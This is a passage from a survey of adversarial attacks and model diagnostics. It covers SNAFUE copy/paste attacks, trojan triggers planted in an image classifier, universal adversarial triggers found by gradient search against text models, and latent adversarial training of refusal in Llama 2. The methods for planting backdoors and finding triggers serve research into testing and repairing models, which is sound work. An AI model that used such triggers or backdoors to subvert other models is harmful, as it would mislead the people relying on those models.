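Copy/paste attacks still needed a person to study the patches, think of an object and try it. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) automated these steps with SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings). An embedding is the list of activations an image produces in one layer of the network, here the last layer before the class scores. Images with similar embeddings get similar scores, even if they look quite different to a person.

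To find objects that make the network label photocopiers as printers, for example, SNAFUE works as follows:

1. Make ten feature-level patches that turn "photocopier" into "printer".
2. Compute the embeddings of these patches and of 265,457 natural images.
3. Discard every natural image for which the network ranks "printer" among its ten likeliest classes.
4. Keep the 300 remaining images whose embeddings are most similar to those of the synthetic patches.
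5. Paste each of the 300 into 50 photographs of photocopiers, and keep the ten that raise the probability of "printer" most.

In this case the search found cats. Step 3 prevents it from returning pictures of printers. The method is fast because it computes the embeddings of the natural images only once and pastes just 300 of them into photographs.

SNAFUE reproduced all nine ImageNet copy/paste attacks that Casper and colleagues knew of. They then ran SNAFUE on each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, targeting the five classes that the network most readily confused with that class, for a total of 5,000 attacks with ten patches each. They also tested 100 attacks between unrelated classes, aiming to make the network mistake items of clothing for vehicles, street signs or traffic lights. They chose these classes because a self-driving car that misses a pedestrian could kill someone.

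| Patches | Share that worked at least half the time |
|---|---|
| SNAFUE, similar classes (50,000 patches) | 6.9% |
| Control: cut from pictures of the target class | 10.4% |
| SNAFUE, best patch of each attack (5,000 patches) | 19% |
| SNAFUE, clothing to traffic (1,000 patches) | 0.1% |

The success rate is the share of patched photographs labelled as the target class, minus the share that already had that label without the patch. For the control, Casper and colleagues cut patches from the middle of pictures of the target class and screened them in the same proportion. A piece of a real printer would produce the label "printer" more reliably than most of SNAFUE's finds. This is unsurprising, since SNAFUE has to avoid anything that the network strongly associates with printers. More notably, objects from other classes did about two-thirds as well as the control patches.

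But the control does not show how much the embedding search contributes. The network already confused these pairs of classes, so almost any distracting object might sometimes switch its prediction from one class to the other. Screening randomly chosen objects in the same way would be a fairer test of the search.

Between unrelated classes, only one of the 1,000 natural patches worked at least half the time, although the synthetic patches usually did. Still, in 87 of the 100 pairs of classes, at least one natural patch fooled the network on at least one photograph. The collection of images may have lacked the right objects. Or the synthetic patches may work because of details that a natural object with the same description lacks, which would make it harder to learn from feature-level attacks.

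Some of the failures between similar classes probably come from the training data. Images of young children made the network label tandem bicycles as tricycles, an understandable association. Other failures have no such explanation. Black and white birds helped to produce the label "killer whale", and red or orange cars the label "fiddler crab". Casper and colleagues attributed these to the network giving different things nearly the same embedding.

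### A test with planted faults

Nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real network, so it is hard to say how many of them a method misses. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore planted known faults. They put 12 trojans, each linking a trigger to a wrong label, into a ResNet50 by altering a small share of the training images and training for two more passes through the data. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

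| Type of trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted patch | A smiley emoji gives "bullfrog" | 92.0–98.0% |
| Style of the whole image | A jelly-bean texture turns "piggy bank" into "ruler" | 82.0–100% |
| Natural object in the scene | A fork gives "cicada" | 30.8–42.8% |

The natural objects are the most realistic triggers. Any network trained on ImageNet is likely to associate forks with food, and the trojan only changes that association from food to an insect.

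Casper and colleagues began with 16 attribution tools, which estimate how much each part of an image contributes to the output and include the saliency maps described earlier. Each tool had the easy task of highlighting a patch trigger that was already in the image. They measured how well each tool's map correlated with the patch's true location, and compared this with the result from an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other tools, including the vanilla gradient, were slightly better than the edge detector on average. Even a perfect result would have had limited value, because an engineer who already has images with the trigger could just look at them.

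Synthesis methods have a harder task, because they must construct the trigger without being given it. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods and two new ones, SNAFUE and a feature-level attack that retrains the whole generator instead of perturbing one layer. A separate group of 100 people evaluated each method. For each trojan, they saw ten images made by the method and chose which of eight possible triggers the images most resembled. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

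| Method | All 12 trojans | Patches | Styles | Natural objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine methods together | 49% | 58% | 8% | 81% |
| Feature-level attack, perturbed generator | 47% | 51% | 12% | 80% |
| Feature-level attack, retrained generator | 42% | 42% | 13% | 71% |
| SNAFUE | 39% | 29% | 10% | 77% |
| Feature visualisation, output neuron, smooth patterns | 37% | 62% | 6% | 45% |
| Pixel-level adversarial patch | 30% | 48% | 18% | 25% |
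| Feature visualisation, inner neurons, smooth patterns | 24% | 29% | 10% | 33% |
| TABOR, an earlier trojan detector | 18% | 20% | 27% | 9% |
| Feature visualisation, output neuron, sum of waves | 12% | 12% | 13% | 11% |
| Feature visualisation, inner neurons, sum of waves | 12% | 11% | 18% | 7% |

Each of the last three columns is an average over four trojans. The four versions of feature visualisation differ in which neurons they excite and in whether they build the image from smooth patterns or from a sum of waves.

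The results varied widely between individual trojans. For the fork, 98% of people identified the trigger from the perturbed generator's images, but only 1% did from the retrained generator's. For the strawberry patch, the figures were 10% and 69%. An engineer can't tell in advance which method will work, which is a good reason to use several, but showing people the images from all nine methods raised the overall identification rate by only two percentage points over the best single method, less than the margin of error.

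No method reliably revealed the styles. TABOR's 27% is probably an accident of the multiple-choice format. Its images look like random noise, and Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise happened to resemble the right answer more than the wrong ones. The format may have inflated other results too, because choosing "fork" from a list of eight is easier than identifying one unprompted. Real faults may also be harder to find than trojans, which networks tend to learn as unusually strong associations.

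SNAFUE can also only return objects that are in its collection of images. Even when Casper and colleagues added the four patch triggers to the collection, SNAFUE ranked the right one among its top ten results in only two cases. In other attacks, its results were hard to interpret. The images that made the model mistake one breed of dog, the redbone, for another, the vizsla, contained brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, any of which might have been the cause.

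### Finding the fault or the ordinary association

On the podcast AXRP in 2023, Daniel Filan asked Casper why anyone should expect synthesis methods to find trojans. If most of the training images labelled "dog" show dogs and a few show Filan's grinning face, a search for images that produce that label should find a dog rather than his face. Casper agreed that such searches are not exhaustive. He added that the better methods succeed because they use generators trained on real images, and that this training also limits how unusual the generated features can be.

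A competition the following year gave an example of Filan's problem. Participants tried to beat the 49% record and to identify four more trojans whose triggers the organisers had kept secret (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*). According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, each participant had only one guess per trojan. One trigger was a potted plant, which made the network answer "punching bag". The participant who used SNAFUE guessed boxing gloves, which are ordinarily associated with punching bags. SNAFUE found only one of the four triggers.

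Two entries, RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs, found all four trojans. RFLA-Gen2, a feature-level attack with a retrained generator, also set a new record on the original 12 trojans. TextCAVs converts words into directions in the network's activations, rather than making images, and measures how strongly the score for a class responds to each direction. Both entries compared the faulty network with a clean one, which helps to separate the planted fault from ordinary associations. An engineer looking for natural faults has no clean copy to compare, so the methods would probably do worse in practice.

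Casper and colleagues concluded that people can now use such methods to find patch and natural-object trojans, but that style trojans are still hard to find. They suggested that current tools may be unable to interpret styles, or that people may be unable to recognise style triggers in the images.

### Crops that add up to a class

Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, build misleading images entirely from pieces of real photographs. To explain why a network predicts "basketball", they take up to 60 images with that prediction and record the activations in a hidden layer. They give more weight to the parts of each image that support the prediction and discard those that count against it. Then they break the activations into six recurring patterns and, for each one, find the best-matching crop from the ImageNet validation images.

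The six crops are meant to show the visual features that lead the network to predict "basketball". Herdt and Otero Baguer test this by stacking the crops into one image and checking whether the network labels it "basketball". The stricter version of the test uses only crops from images that the network had labelled as something else. In the basketball example, the crops came from images labelled balloon, racket, volleyball (twice), wooden spoon and rugby ball, and the network labelled the combined image "basketball".

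With a standard ResNet50 and its last convolutional layer, the stricter test succeeded for 710 of the 1,000 classes. It succeeded for 941 when the crops could also come from images with the right label. Some of the 710 successes are not mistakes by the network, because Herdt and Otero Baguer excluded images according to the network's predictions, not their contents. A photograph labelled "racket" may well have a ball in it.

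An adversarially trained ResNet50 gave lower figures, 42.9% in the stricter test and 72.8% in the easier one. It may be harder to fool with a collection of loose parts, or the crops may be worse at capturing what it responds to. The lower figure in the easier test suggests that the crops account for at least part of the difference.

Crops for a single class can be too general to explain why the network predicted that class rather than a similar one. For example, the crops for "Alaskan malamute" were almost indistinguishable from those for "Siberian husky". When Herdt and Otero Baguer combined the malamute crops, the network gave "Eskimo dog" a probability of 37% and "Alaskan malamute" only 14%. They therefore trained a linear classifier to separate the activations that support one class from those that support the other, and chose new crops from the malamute side. These crops raised the probability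 of "Alaskan malamute" to 50%.

### Changing one attribute at a time

A patch or a crop can change many things at once, so it is hard to know which of them the network responded to. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) introduces Detect, a tool that changes a single attribute of a generated picture. It uses StyleGAN, a generator whose internal channels tend to control separate attributes, such as the shape of the eyebrows or the presence of glasses.

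Detect first computes how much the network's score for a class changes with each channel. If $G$ is the generator, $s_i$ one of its channels and $F_t$ the score for class $t$,

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\partial F_t(G(s))}{\partial s_i}$$

This is like a saliency map, but for the attributes of a picture instead of its pixels. Detect keeps the channels with the largest values and visibly changes each one in the direction that lowers the score. A vision-language model, which can describe images in words, then classifies the altered attribute as relevant or irrelevant to the task. If changing an irrelevant attribute moves the score a lot, Detect reports a fault. If the attribute is relevant, Detect keeps adjusting it to find the point where the label changes.

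In examples from Chen and colleagues, changing the eyebrows, facial expression or sunlight in pictures of people lowered the confidence of a classifier that detects glasses, and sometimes reversed its answer. Across their experiments, fully fine-tuned convolutional networks tended to rely on local cues, such as a trait that often accompanies the right answer. Transformers trained with weaker supervision relied more on the overall scene.

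The method needs a StyleGAN trained on the same kind of images as the classifier. StyleGAN's channels also do not separate attributes perfectly, so adding glasses may slightly alter the eyebrows. Chen and colleagues ignore such side effects when the main change is relevant to the task, but doing so could sometimes hide a real fault.

### From generated pictures to real ones

Even a realistic generated picture may not resemble anything the network will encounter in use. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) therefore uses generated pictures only to search for real ones. It looks for images for which a vision-language model wrongly answers "yes" to questions such as "Can you see a leopard in this image?"

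DASH adjusts the input $c$ of a diffusion model, a type of generator that usually makes pictures by removing noise from them step by step. If $g(c)$ is the resulting picture, DASH minimises

$$-\log p_{\text{model}}\big(\text{Yes} \mid g(c)\big) - \log\big(1 - p_{\text{detector}}(\text{leopard} \mid g(c))\big)$$

The first part rewards pictures for which the model answers "yes". The second penalises pictures in which a separate object detector finds a leopard, so DASH cannot succeed by generating one. This penalty serves much the same purpose as the disguise terms in the earlier attacks.

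DASH makes 50 such pictures for each object and uses them to find similar photographs in ReLAION-5B, a large collection of images from the web. It keeps the photographs for which the model's output is "yes" but the detector doesn't find the object. It then searches for more photographs like these to check that the mistake is systematic, and groups the results. Because people do not check every image, some may contain the object. Augustin and colleagues reduced this risk by rejecting an image even if the detector had only low confidence that the object was there.

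For comparison, Augustin and colleagues also ran the search with text descriptions from a language model, which had to guess what might mislead a vision-language model. With PaliGemma, an open model from Google, the descriptions led to 1,892 groups of misleading photographs, and the optimised pictures led to 3,895. Most of the failures found from descriptions were easy to understand, such as PaliGemma reporting a ptarmigan, a mountain bird, on an empty mountainside. The optimised pictures also revealed less obvious failures, such as PaliGemma repeatedly reporting leopards in photographs of beads. Augustin and colleagues note that "leopard beads" exist, which might explain the association, but the beads in these photographs were of other kinds, so the cause remains uncertain.

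The two searches found more than 19,000 groups across three models and 380 objects, with about 950,000 photographs in total. Many of the photographs also misled other models, including Qwen2-VL-72B, one of the best open models of the time.

### Whether a diagnosis leads to a repair

For several years, researchers were better at finding these failures than at fixing them. The trojan benchmark tested whether people could identify a trigger, but not whether they could remove it. In 2022, Casper and colleagues proposed using SNAFUE's results for adversarial training or as a guide for editing a network directly, but left this to future research.

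In an early training experiment, after developing their feature-level attacks, Casper and colleagues took five pairs of similar classes, such as lion and tiger, and trained the network on images with and without the attacks. Its accuracy in telling the two classes apart rose by an average of 42 points, and by 60 points for patch attacks. A network can therefore learn to resist such attacks, at least when it only has to choose between two classes. The results do not show how well it would resist new attacks designed after the training, and attacks of that kind defeated many defences against pixel attacks.

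More recent methods also repair the models they diagnose. Augustin and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma on the photographs that DASH had found, after which it reported fewer objects that were not in the image. Because these were real photographs, the improvement is less likely to depend on the quirks of an image generator.

*SafeFix* (2025) starts from a diagnosis of the attributes that a classifier's failures share, rather than from an attack. A diffusion model generates more images with those attributes, a vision-language model removes the incorrect ones, and the classifier trains on the rest. This improved accuracy and reduced failures in under-represented groups on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and on a ten-class version of ImageNet. The generated images can carry the diffusion model's biases. SafeFix also works from a fixed list of attributes, so it cannot repair a failure like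 the leopards among the beads unless beads are already on the list.

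## Text classifiers and language models

An attacker can change a pixel by one step in 255, but the smallest possible edit to a text model's input replaces, adds or deletes a whole token, which is a word or a piece of a word. A reader can see every such edit, and some edits change what the sentence means. An attack on text therefore can't rely on a small perturbation budget to keep the right answer the same.

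An attacker can swap words for synonyms, insert text that has no bearing on the right answer, or leave the text alone and perturb the numbers inside the model. A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token, and its layers then compute hidden activations from these embeddings. Embeddings and activations vary continuously, so PGD works on them much as it does on pixels. But a perturbed embedding usually matches no real word, so nobody can read it. According to *Interpretation of Black Box NLP Models* (2022), Sato and colleagues dealt with this by steering the perturbation towards the embeddings of existing words.

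Swapping words requires a search. As Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, point out, a text of $N$ words with $M$ synonyms for each has $(M+1)^N - 1$ altered versions. For 20 words with ten synonyms each, that is almost $7 \times 10^{20}$. The input gradient helps to narrow the search. If $e$ is the embedding of the current word and $e'$ that of a candidate, the swap changes the loss by roughly

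$$(e' - e)^\top \nabla_{e} L$$

The gradient is the same one that FGSM and saliency maps use, taken with respect to embeddings instead of pixels. The estimate can be wrong because a swap changes the embedding a lot, so attackers often check the most promising candidates by running the model on them.

### Distractor sentences

Pixel attacks usually expose a model that reacts to changes it should ignore. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, looked for the opposite fault, a model that ignores changes it should react to. They used SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which each answer is a phrase from the paragraph. Their attack adds one sentence to the end of the paragraph:

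1. Change the question's meaning by replacing names, numbers, nouns or adjectives. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign television.
2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one, such as "Central Park".
3. Turn the new question and the fake answer into a statement.
4. Have people correct the grammar and reject any sentence that contradicts the real answer.
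5. Of the sentences that remain, up to five, use the one that produces the model's worst answer.

In the example, the raw statement is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." It does not answer the original question, but it shares many words with it.

Jia and Liang tested sixteen published models and scored the overlap between each model's answer and the right one out of 100. The models' average fell from 75.4 to 36.4. People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, partly because people make occasional mistakes and step 5 picks the worst of several attempts. With a single sentence chosen at random, people scored 89.2 and the models averaged 46.6.

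The models seem to have taken answers from text that resembled the question, whether or not it was about the same thing. In 96.6% of the failures that Jia and Liang analysed, the model's answer came from the added sentence. One of the models was also more likely to resist the attack when four consecutive words of the question appeared in the original paragraph. Such a match was present in 41.5% of its successes and 21.0% of its failures.

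Jia and Liang then retrained one model with distractors in its training paragraphs.

| Test paragraphs | Ordinary training | Training with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Distractor at the end | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Distractor at the start, with different fake answers | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The third row suggests that the model had mostly learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers, although the second row alone looks like a successful repair. Networks trained on FGSM images overfitted to that attack in much the same way.

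### From one paraphrase to a rule

Each distractor fits only one question. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) wanted to describe failures that recur, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) outlines their method. A program paraphrases each input that the model gets right until a paraphrase changes the prediction or the paraphrases drift too far from the original meaning. It then turns the successful edits into general rules, such as replacing "what" before a noun with "which". It discards rules that alter the meaning and selects a small set that causes many errors with little repetition. Finally, a person decides which rules reveal bugs.

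Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on reading comprehension, questions about images, and sentiment analysis (deciding whether a text is positive or negative). They also asked experts to write rules. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) reports that the program's rules changed the model's predictions more often than the experts' rules did. An engineer can read such a rule and count how often it causes an error, which is hard to do with a pixel perturbation. A person is still needed at the end, because an automatic similarity score can miss a change of meaning.

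### One trigger for many inputs

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for a short sequence of tokens that causes the same error wherever it appears. If $t$ is the trigger, $x$ an input and $\tilde{y}$ the wrong output they want, they minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L(\tilde{y},\, f(t; x))\big]$$

The search starts from a filler such as "the the the" and repeatedly replaces tokens, using the gradient estimate above. A trigger, like the patches that work on many photographs, cannot depend on the details of one input, so it is more likely to reveal a general pattern in the model's behavior.

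The clearest case came from SNLI, a set of sentence pairs for which a model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. When Wallace and colleagues put the word "nobody" in front of the second sentence, one model labelled 99.43% of the implied sentences as contradictions. Another model, which they had not used to find the word, fell from 90.88% accuracy on such pairs to 0.50%.

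The word "championship" does not obviously change the meaning the way "nobody" arguably does, yet it reduced the first model's accuracy on these pairs from 89.46% to 0.06%.

Wallace and colleagues traced the failure to the training data. Certain words in SNLI's second sentences tend to appear with certain labels, and "nobody" has the strongest statistical association with contradiction. To test this explanation, they picked other words from the statistics alone. The word "no" reduced accuracy to 2.26%, "tv" to 1.45% and "naked" to 3.77%. Like copy/paste attacks, these results are good evidence for the diagnosis because the explanation predicted failures that the original search had not produced.

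The search probably missed another shortcut. On contradictory pairs, the triggers lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 points on average. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models tend to choose "implied" when the two sentences share many words. A fixed trigger can't exploit this tendency because it can't share words with every first sentence.

On SQuAD, Wallace and colleagues added triggers containing a chosen answer to the paragraphs. One trigger made a model answer "new york" to 46.7% of "where" questions. Word statistics explained only part of these results, so the researchers cut each question down to its question word. The triggers for "who", "when" and "where" then succeeded every time, and the one for "why" succeeded 96.0% of the time. The models evidently relied heavily on finding an answer of the right type, such as a place for "where". The models must also have used the rest of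 the question, since the triggers failed on more than half of the full questions.

*Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) later found a similar weakness in fact-checking. Eight of the 18 strongest triggers were negation words such as "nothing" and "nobody". The objection about meaning is stronger here. The triggers were less effective when the search also had to preserve the claim's meaning, so some of the original "errors" may have been reasonable responses to a changed claim.

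Many triggers do not help an engineer understand what a model has learned. When Wallace and colleagues searched for a film review trigger without obvious sentiment words, they found the nonsense phrase "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. The trigger they found for GPT-2, an early language model that writes text, was also nonsense.

Researchers can also design adversarial inputs to find out which rule a model has learned. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024) describes a dataset with simple rules, such as whether a text contains the word "dog", and 15 types of attack. Only an input with "DOG" can show whether the learned rule is case-sensitive. But a perfect score does not prove that the model uses the intended rule. A model that appears to detect "lizard" might also accept a made-up word that never occurs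 in the tests.

### Whether adversarial training makes text models easier to explain

Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, writes that adversarial training often gives image classifiers features that people find more interpretable, but that other kinds of data lack this link between robust features and human perception. The claim is plausible, but Cresswell cites thin evidence for it, only Jia and Liang's study, which did not examine explanations, and a paper on attacks against speech recognition. Two studies of text classifiers test the claim more directly.

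Yoo and Qi reduced the computation needed for adversarial training enough to make it practical for text. Before each pass through the data, their program attacks the model by swapping words for synonyms in part of the training set, 20% by default. The model then trains on the original and altered texts together. They explained the resulting models' predictions with LIME, which runs a model on many altered copies of one text and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's weights indicate how important each word is.

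To measure faithfulness, Yoo and Qi deleted the words that LIME ranked highest, up to ten per text, and recorded the average drop in the model's confidence. A larger drop suggests that the model depended on those words.

| Model and training | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 7.78 | 33.43 | 12.78 |
| BERT, adversarial, synonyms | 10.74 | 34.25 | 13.18 |
| BERT, adversarial, words that fit the context | 9.12 | 32.17 | 11.14 |
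| RoBERTa, ordinary | 0.35 | 0.01 | −1.09 |
| RoBERTa, adversarial, synonyms | 0.43 | 0.45 | −1.01 |

BERT and RoBERTa are language models from 2018 and 2019. The three datasets contain reviews. Yoo and Qi concluded that training with synonyms improves interpretability, but only the gain for BERT on IMDB is large. They don't report how much these scores vary across training runs, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. With the other method of choosing replacement words, two of BERT's three scores fell. RoBERTa's scores are so close to zero that LIME's explanations were almost useless before and after training.

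The training also made the models only modestly more robust. On IMDB, the success rate of the attack used in training fell from 42.9% to 12.7% for BERT. The success rate of TextFooler, another synonym attack, fell only from 85.0% to 66.0%, and on Yelp it rose slightly. The explanations may therefore have changed little because the models gained little robustness, rather than because of something special about text.

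Chen and Ji (2022), in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*, asked whether a model gives the same answer for the same reasons after an attack. They used Integrated Gradients to rank the words in a text and in its adversarial version by importance to the prediction. They then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. With BERT on news articles, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 11.84% to 30.67%, but agreement fell from 0.39 to 0.25, meaning the model's apparent reasons became less consistent.

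That was an extreme case. Chen and Ji tested four models on four datasets with two attacks, for a total of 32 comparisons. Accuracy under attack rose in all of them, while agreement rose in 14, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 6. Agreement mostly rose for the two older architectures, but it fell in 9 of 16 comparisons for BERT and DeBERTa, which are transformers, the type of network used in today's language models.

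Chen and Ji's own method, FLAT, learns an importance score $\phi$ for every word in the vocabulary. Besides the usual loss on original and altered texts, it penalises the difference between the score of a replaced word and that of its substitute:

$$L_{\text{pred}} + \gamma \sum_{i:\, x_i \ne x'_i} |\phi_{x_i} - \phi_{x'_i}|$$

FLAT produced higher agreement than ordinary training in all 32 comparisons. In the news example, agreement reached 0.45 and accuracy under attack was 32.29%. So training can make explanations more consistent when it is designed to, but robustness alone did not reliably do so. Consistent explanations may still be wrong, and Chen and Ji did not test for that.

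Adversarial training can be expected to improve explanations less for text classifiers than for image classifiers. A saliency map of a photograph can change from apparent noise into the outline of a dog, which anyone will notice. An explanation of a text classifier is already a list of readable words with scores, so there is no comparable visual improvement to gain.

### Perturbing hidden activations

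For large language models, searching for the worst text at every training step is slow. Latent adversarial training perturbs the hidden activations instead, which avoids the cost of searching over tokens, as *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) explains. If $h$ stands for the layers before the perturbation and $g$ for those after it, the training problem is

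$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(g(h(x) + \delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) gives a further reason for the method. Hidden layers represent concepts more abstractly than the input does, so robustness in those layers may produce more lasting changes. The disadvantage for diagnosis is that the worst activation may not correspond to any text a user could write.

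*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) examines how this training changes the way the chat version of Llama 2 7B represents the refusal of harmful requests. The researchers recorded the model's activations for 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and broke the differences down into components, ordered by how much of the variation each accounts for.

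| Version of the model | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 4.8% |
| Adversarial training on embeddings | 43.8% | 4.8% |
| Latent adversarial training | 54% | 20% |

Latent adversarial training concentrated about 74% of the representation's variation in two components, although Abbas and colleagues had expected the perturbations to spread the representation out. Someone studying the behaviour would have fewer directions to examine, but they were unsure what those directions mean. Adversarial training on embeddings slightly reduced the concentration, so the effect does not hold for adversarial training in general.

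Training on perturbed embeddings did simplify a smaller model, GPT-2 Small, in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026). Elimadi continued training the model on the same text with and without the perturbations, then compared how the two versions completed sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to". Both completed at least 99.4% of these correctly.

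To count the features involved, Elimadi used a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large set. The robust model used 1,196 features on this task, 26% fewer than the standard model's 1,612. Elimadi also looked for each model's circuit, the smallest set of internal connections that reproduces the behaviour. The table shows how many of the 32,491 connections each model needed to recover a given share of that behaviour.

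| Share of the behaviour recovered | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Fewer features did not always mean a smaller circuit. For a rough account of the behaviour, the robust and standard models needed circuits of the same size, though Elimadi tested only certain sizes, so these ties may hide differences. A nearly complete account involved about half of the standard model's connections, and the robust model needed fewer. This advantage at 90% and 95% is more secure, because it appeared in all four robust models that passed Elimadi's checks and in another pair trained on different text.

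The robust model may be simpler partly because it is less capable. On a second task, completing a date with a later year, it scored 0.442, while the standard model scored 0.671. GPT-2 Small has only 124 million parameters, and Elimadi did not test whether people found the robust model easier to understand.

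## How adversarial training changes saliency maps

In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, for standard and robust classifiers of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and Restricted ImageNet. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while the robust networks' gradients followed edges and other details that a person would pick out. The researchers only rescaled the values and clipped the extremes for display, so the difference came from the networks rather than from a smoothing method such as SmoothGrad.

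Researchers call gradients of this kind perceptually aligned. Tsipras and colleagues used PGD to follow the gradients of robust and standard networks on CIFAR-10 photographs, with an ℓ2 budget of 4.7, about 15 times the training budget. With a robust network, the result often looked like a picture of another class, while with a standard network it looked like the original photograph with noise added. The robust network's result is also evidence against gradient masking, since useless gradients would not lead to a recognisable picture.

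Tsipras and colleagues called these experiments exploratory, and their evidence was a set of example images. Other researchers then looked for ways to measure the difference.

### Shape and texture

In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) compared standard and adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet (a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes) and Caltech-256 (photographs in 257 categories). In SmoothGrad maps, the adversarially trained networks responded to fewer pixels, mostly along the contours of objects. Standard networks were already known to rely on textures such as fur, so Zhang and Zhu suspected that adversarial training had made the networks rely more on shape.

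To test this, Zhang and Zhu altered the test images. One method repainted each photograph in the style of a random painting, which replaces the textures but keeps the large shapes. Another cut each photograph into squares and shuffled them, which keeps the textures but destroys the shapes. For each network, they counted only the images it had classified correctly before the change. Because robust networks are less accurate on clean images, they also tested an underfitted standard network with similarly low accuracy.

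| Training | Caltech-256, clean | Caltech-256, repainted | Tiny ImageNet, clean | Tiny ImageNet, repainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.3% | 16.8% | 72.0% | 7.3% |
| Standard, underfitted | 69.0% | 9.8% | 60.4% | 7.2% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ 1/255 | 79.1% | 22.1% | 69.4% | 18.3% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66.4% | 19.8% | 54.4% | 18.8% |
| PGD, ℓ2 4 | 74.1% | 22.5% | 64.2% | 21.1% |
| FGSM, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 70.9% | 21.2% | 66.2% | 15.1% |

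The adversarially trained networks did better on the repainted photographs, but the underfitted network did not, so lower clean accuracy cannot explain the difference. Shuffling the squares usually hurt the adversarially trained networks more than the standard ones, as Zhang and Zhu had expected.

However, even the best network in the table got more than three-quarters of the repainted photographs wrong. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports that the hidden neurons of robust networks favour neither shape nor texture strongly and mostly detect simple, low-level features. It may be more accurate to say that robust networks ignore fine detail, which includes most texture. When Zhang and Zhu removed the fine detail from Caltech-256 photographs, a robust network still classified 71.1% correctly and the standard one 15.8%. When they kept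 only the fine detail, the robust network got 3.6% right and the standard one 16.5%.

The FGSM-trained network for Tiny ImageNet classified only 0.01% of images correctly under PGD, no better than the standard network, but it was twice as accurate as that network on repainted photographs. A network can therefore rely less on texture without becoming robust.

### Fewer bright pixels

A map that highlights a few pixels is easier to read than one that spreads importance over the whole image. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, measured this with the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. Take the absolute values in a map, $v_{(1)}$ to $v_{(d)}$, sorted from smallest to largest:

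$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{v_{(k)}}{\|v\|_1}\cdot\frac{d-k+0.5}{d}$$

Here $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the values. For a map of four pixels, the values 1, 1, 1 and 1 give an index of 0, and the values 1, 1, 2 and 6 give 0.4. If one pixel has all the importance, the index is 0.75, the maximum for four pixels. The maximum for $d$ values is $1 - 1/d$, which is very close to 1 for a photograph with thousands of values.

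Chalasani and colleagues computed Integrated Gradients for networks trained on three image datasets and for logistic regression models trained on two tabular datasets, one about mushrooms and one about spam. They compared ℓ∞ adversarial training with ℓ1 regularisation, a common technique that pushes many weights to zero by penalising the sum of their absolute values.

| Data | Gini gain, adversarial training | Accuracy lost | Gini gain, ℓ1 regularisation | Accuracy lost |
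|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 | 0.8 points | 0.004 | 0.4 points |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.06 | 4.7 points | 0.008 | 3.4 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.57 points | 0.022 | 1.51 points |
| Mushroom | 0.06 | 2.5 points | 0.06 | 2.6 points |
| Spambase | 0.17 | 0.9 points | 0.15 | 0.1 points |

In a logistic regression model, sparse weights lead directly to sparse explanations, so the two methods did about equally well on the tabular data. In the image networks, ℓ1 regularisation made far less difference, so something other than sparser weights probably makes the saliency maps of robust image networks sparser.

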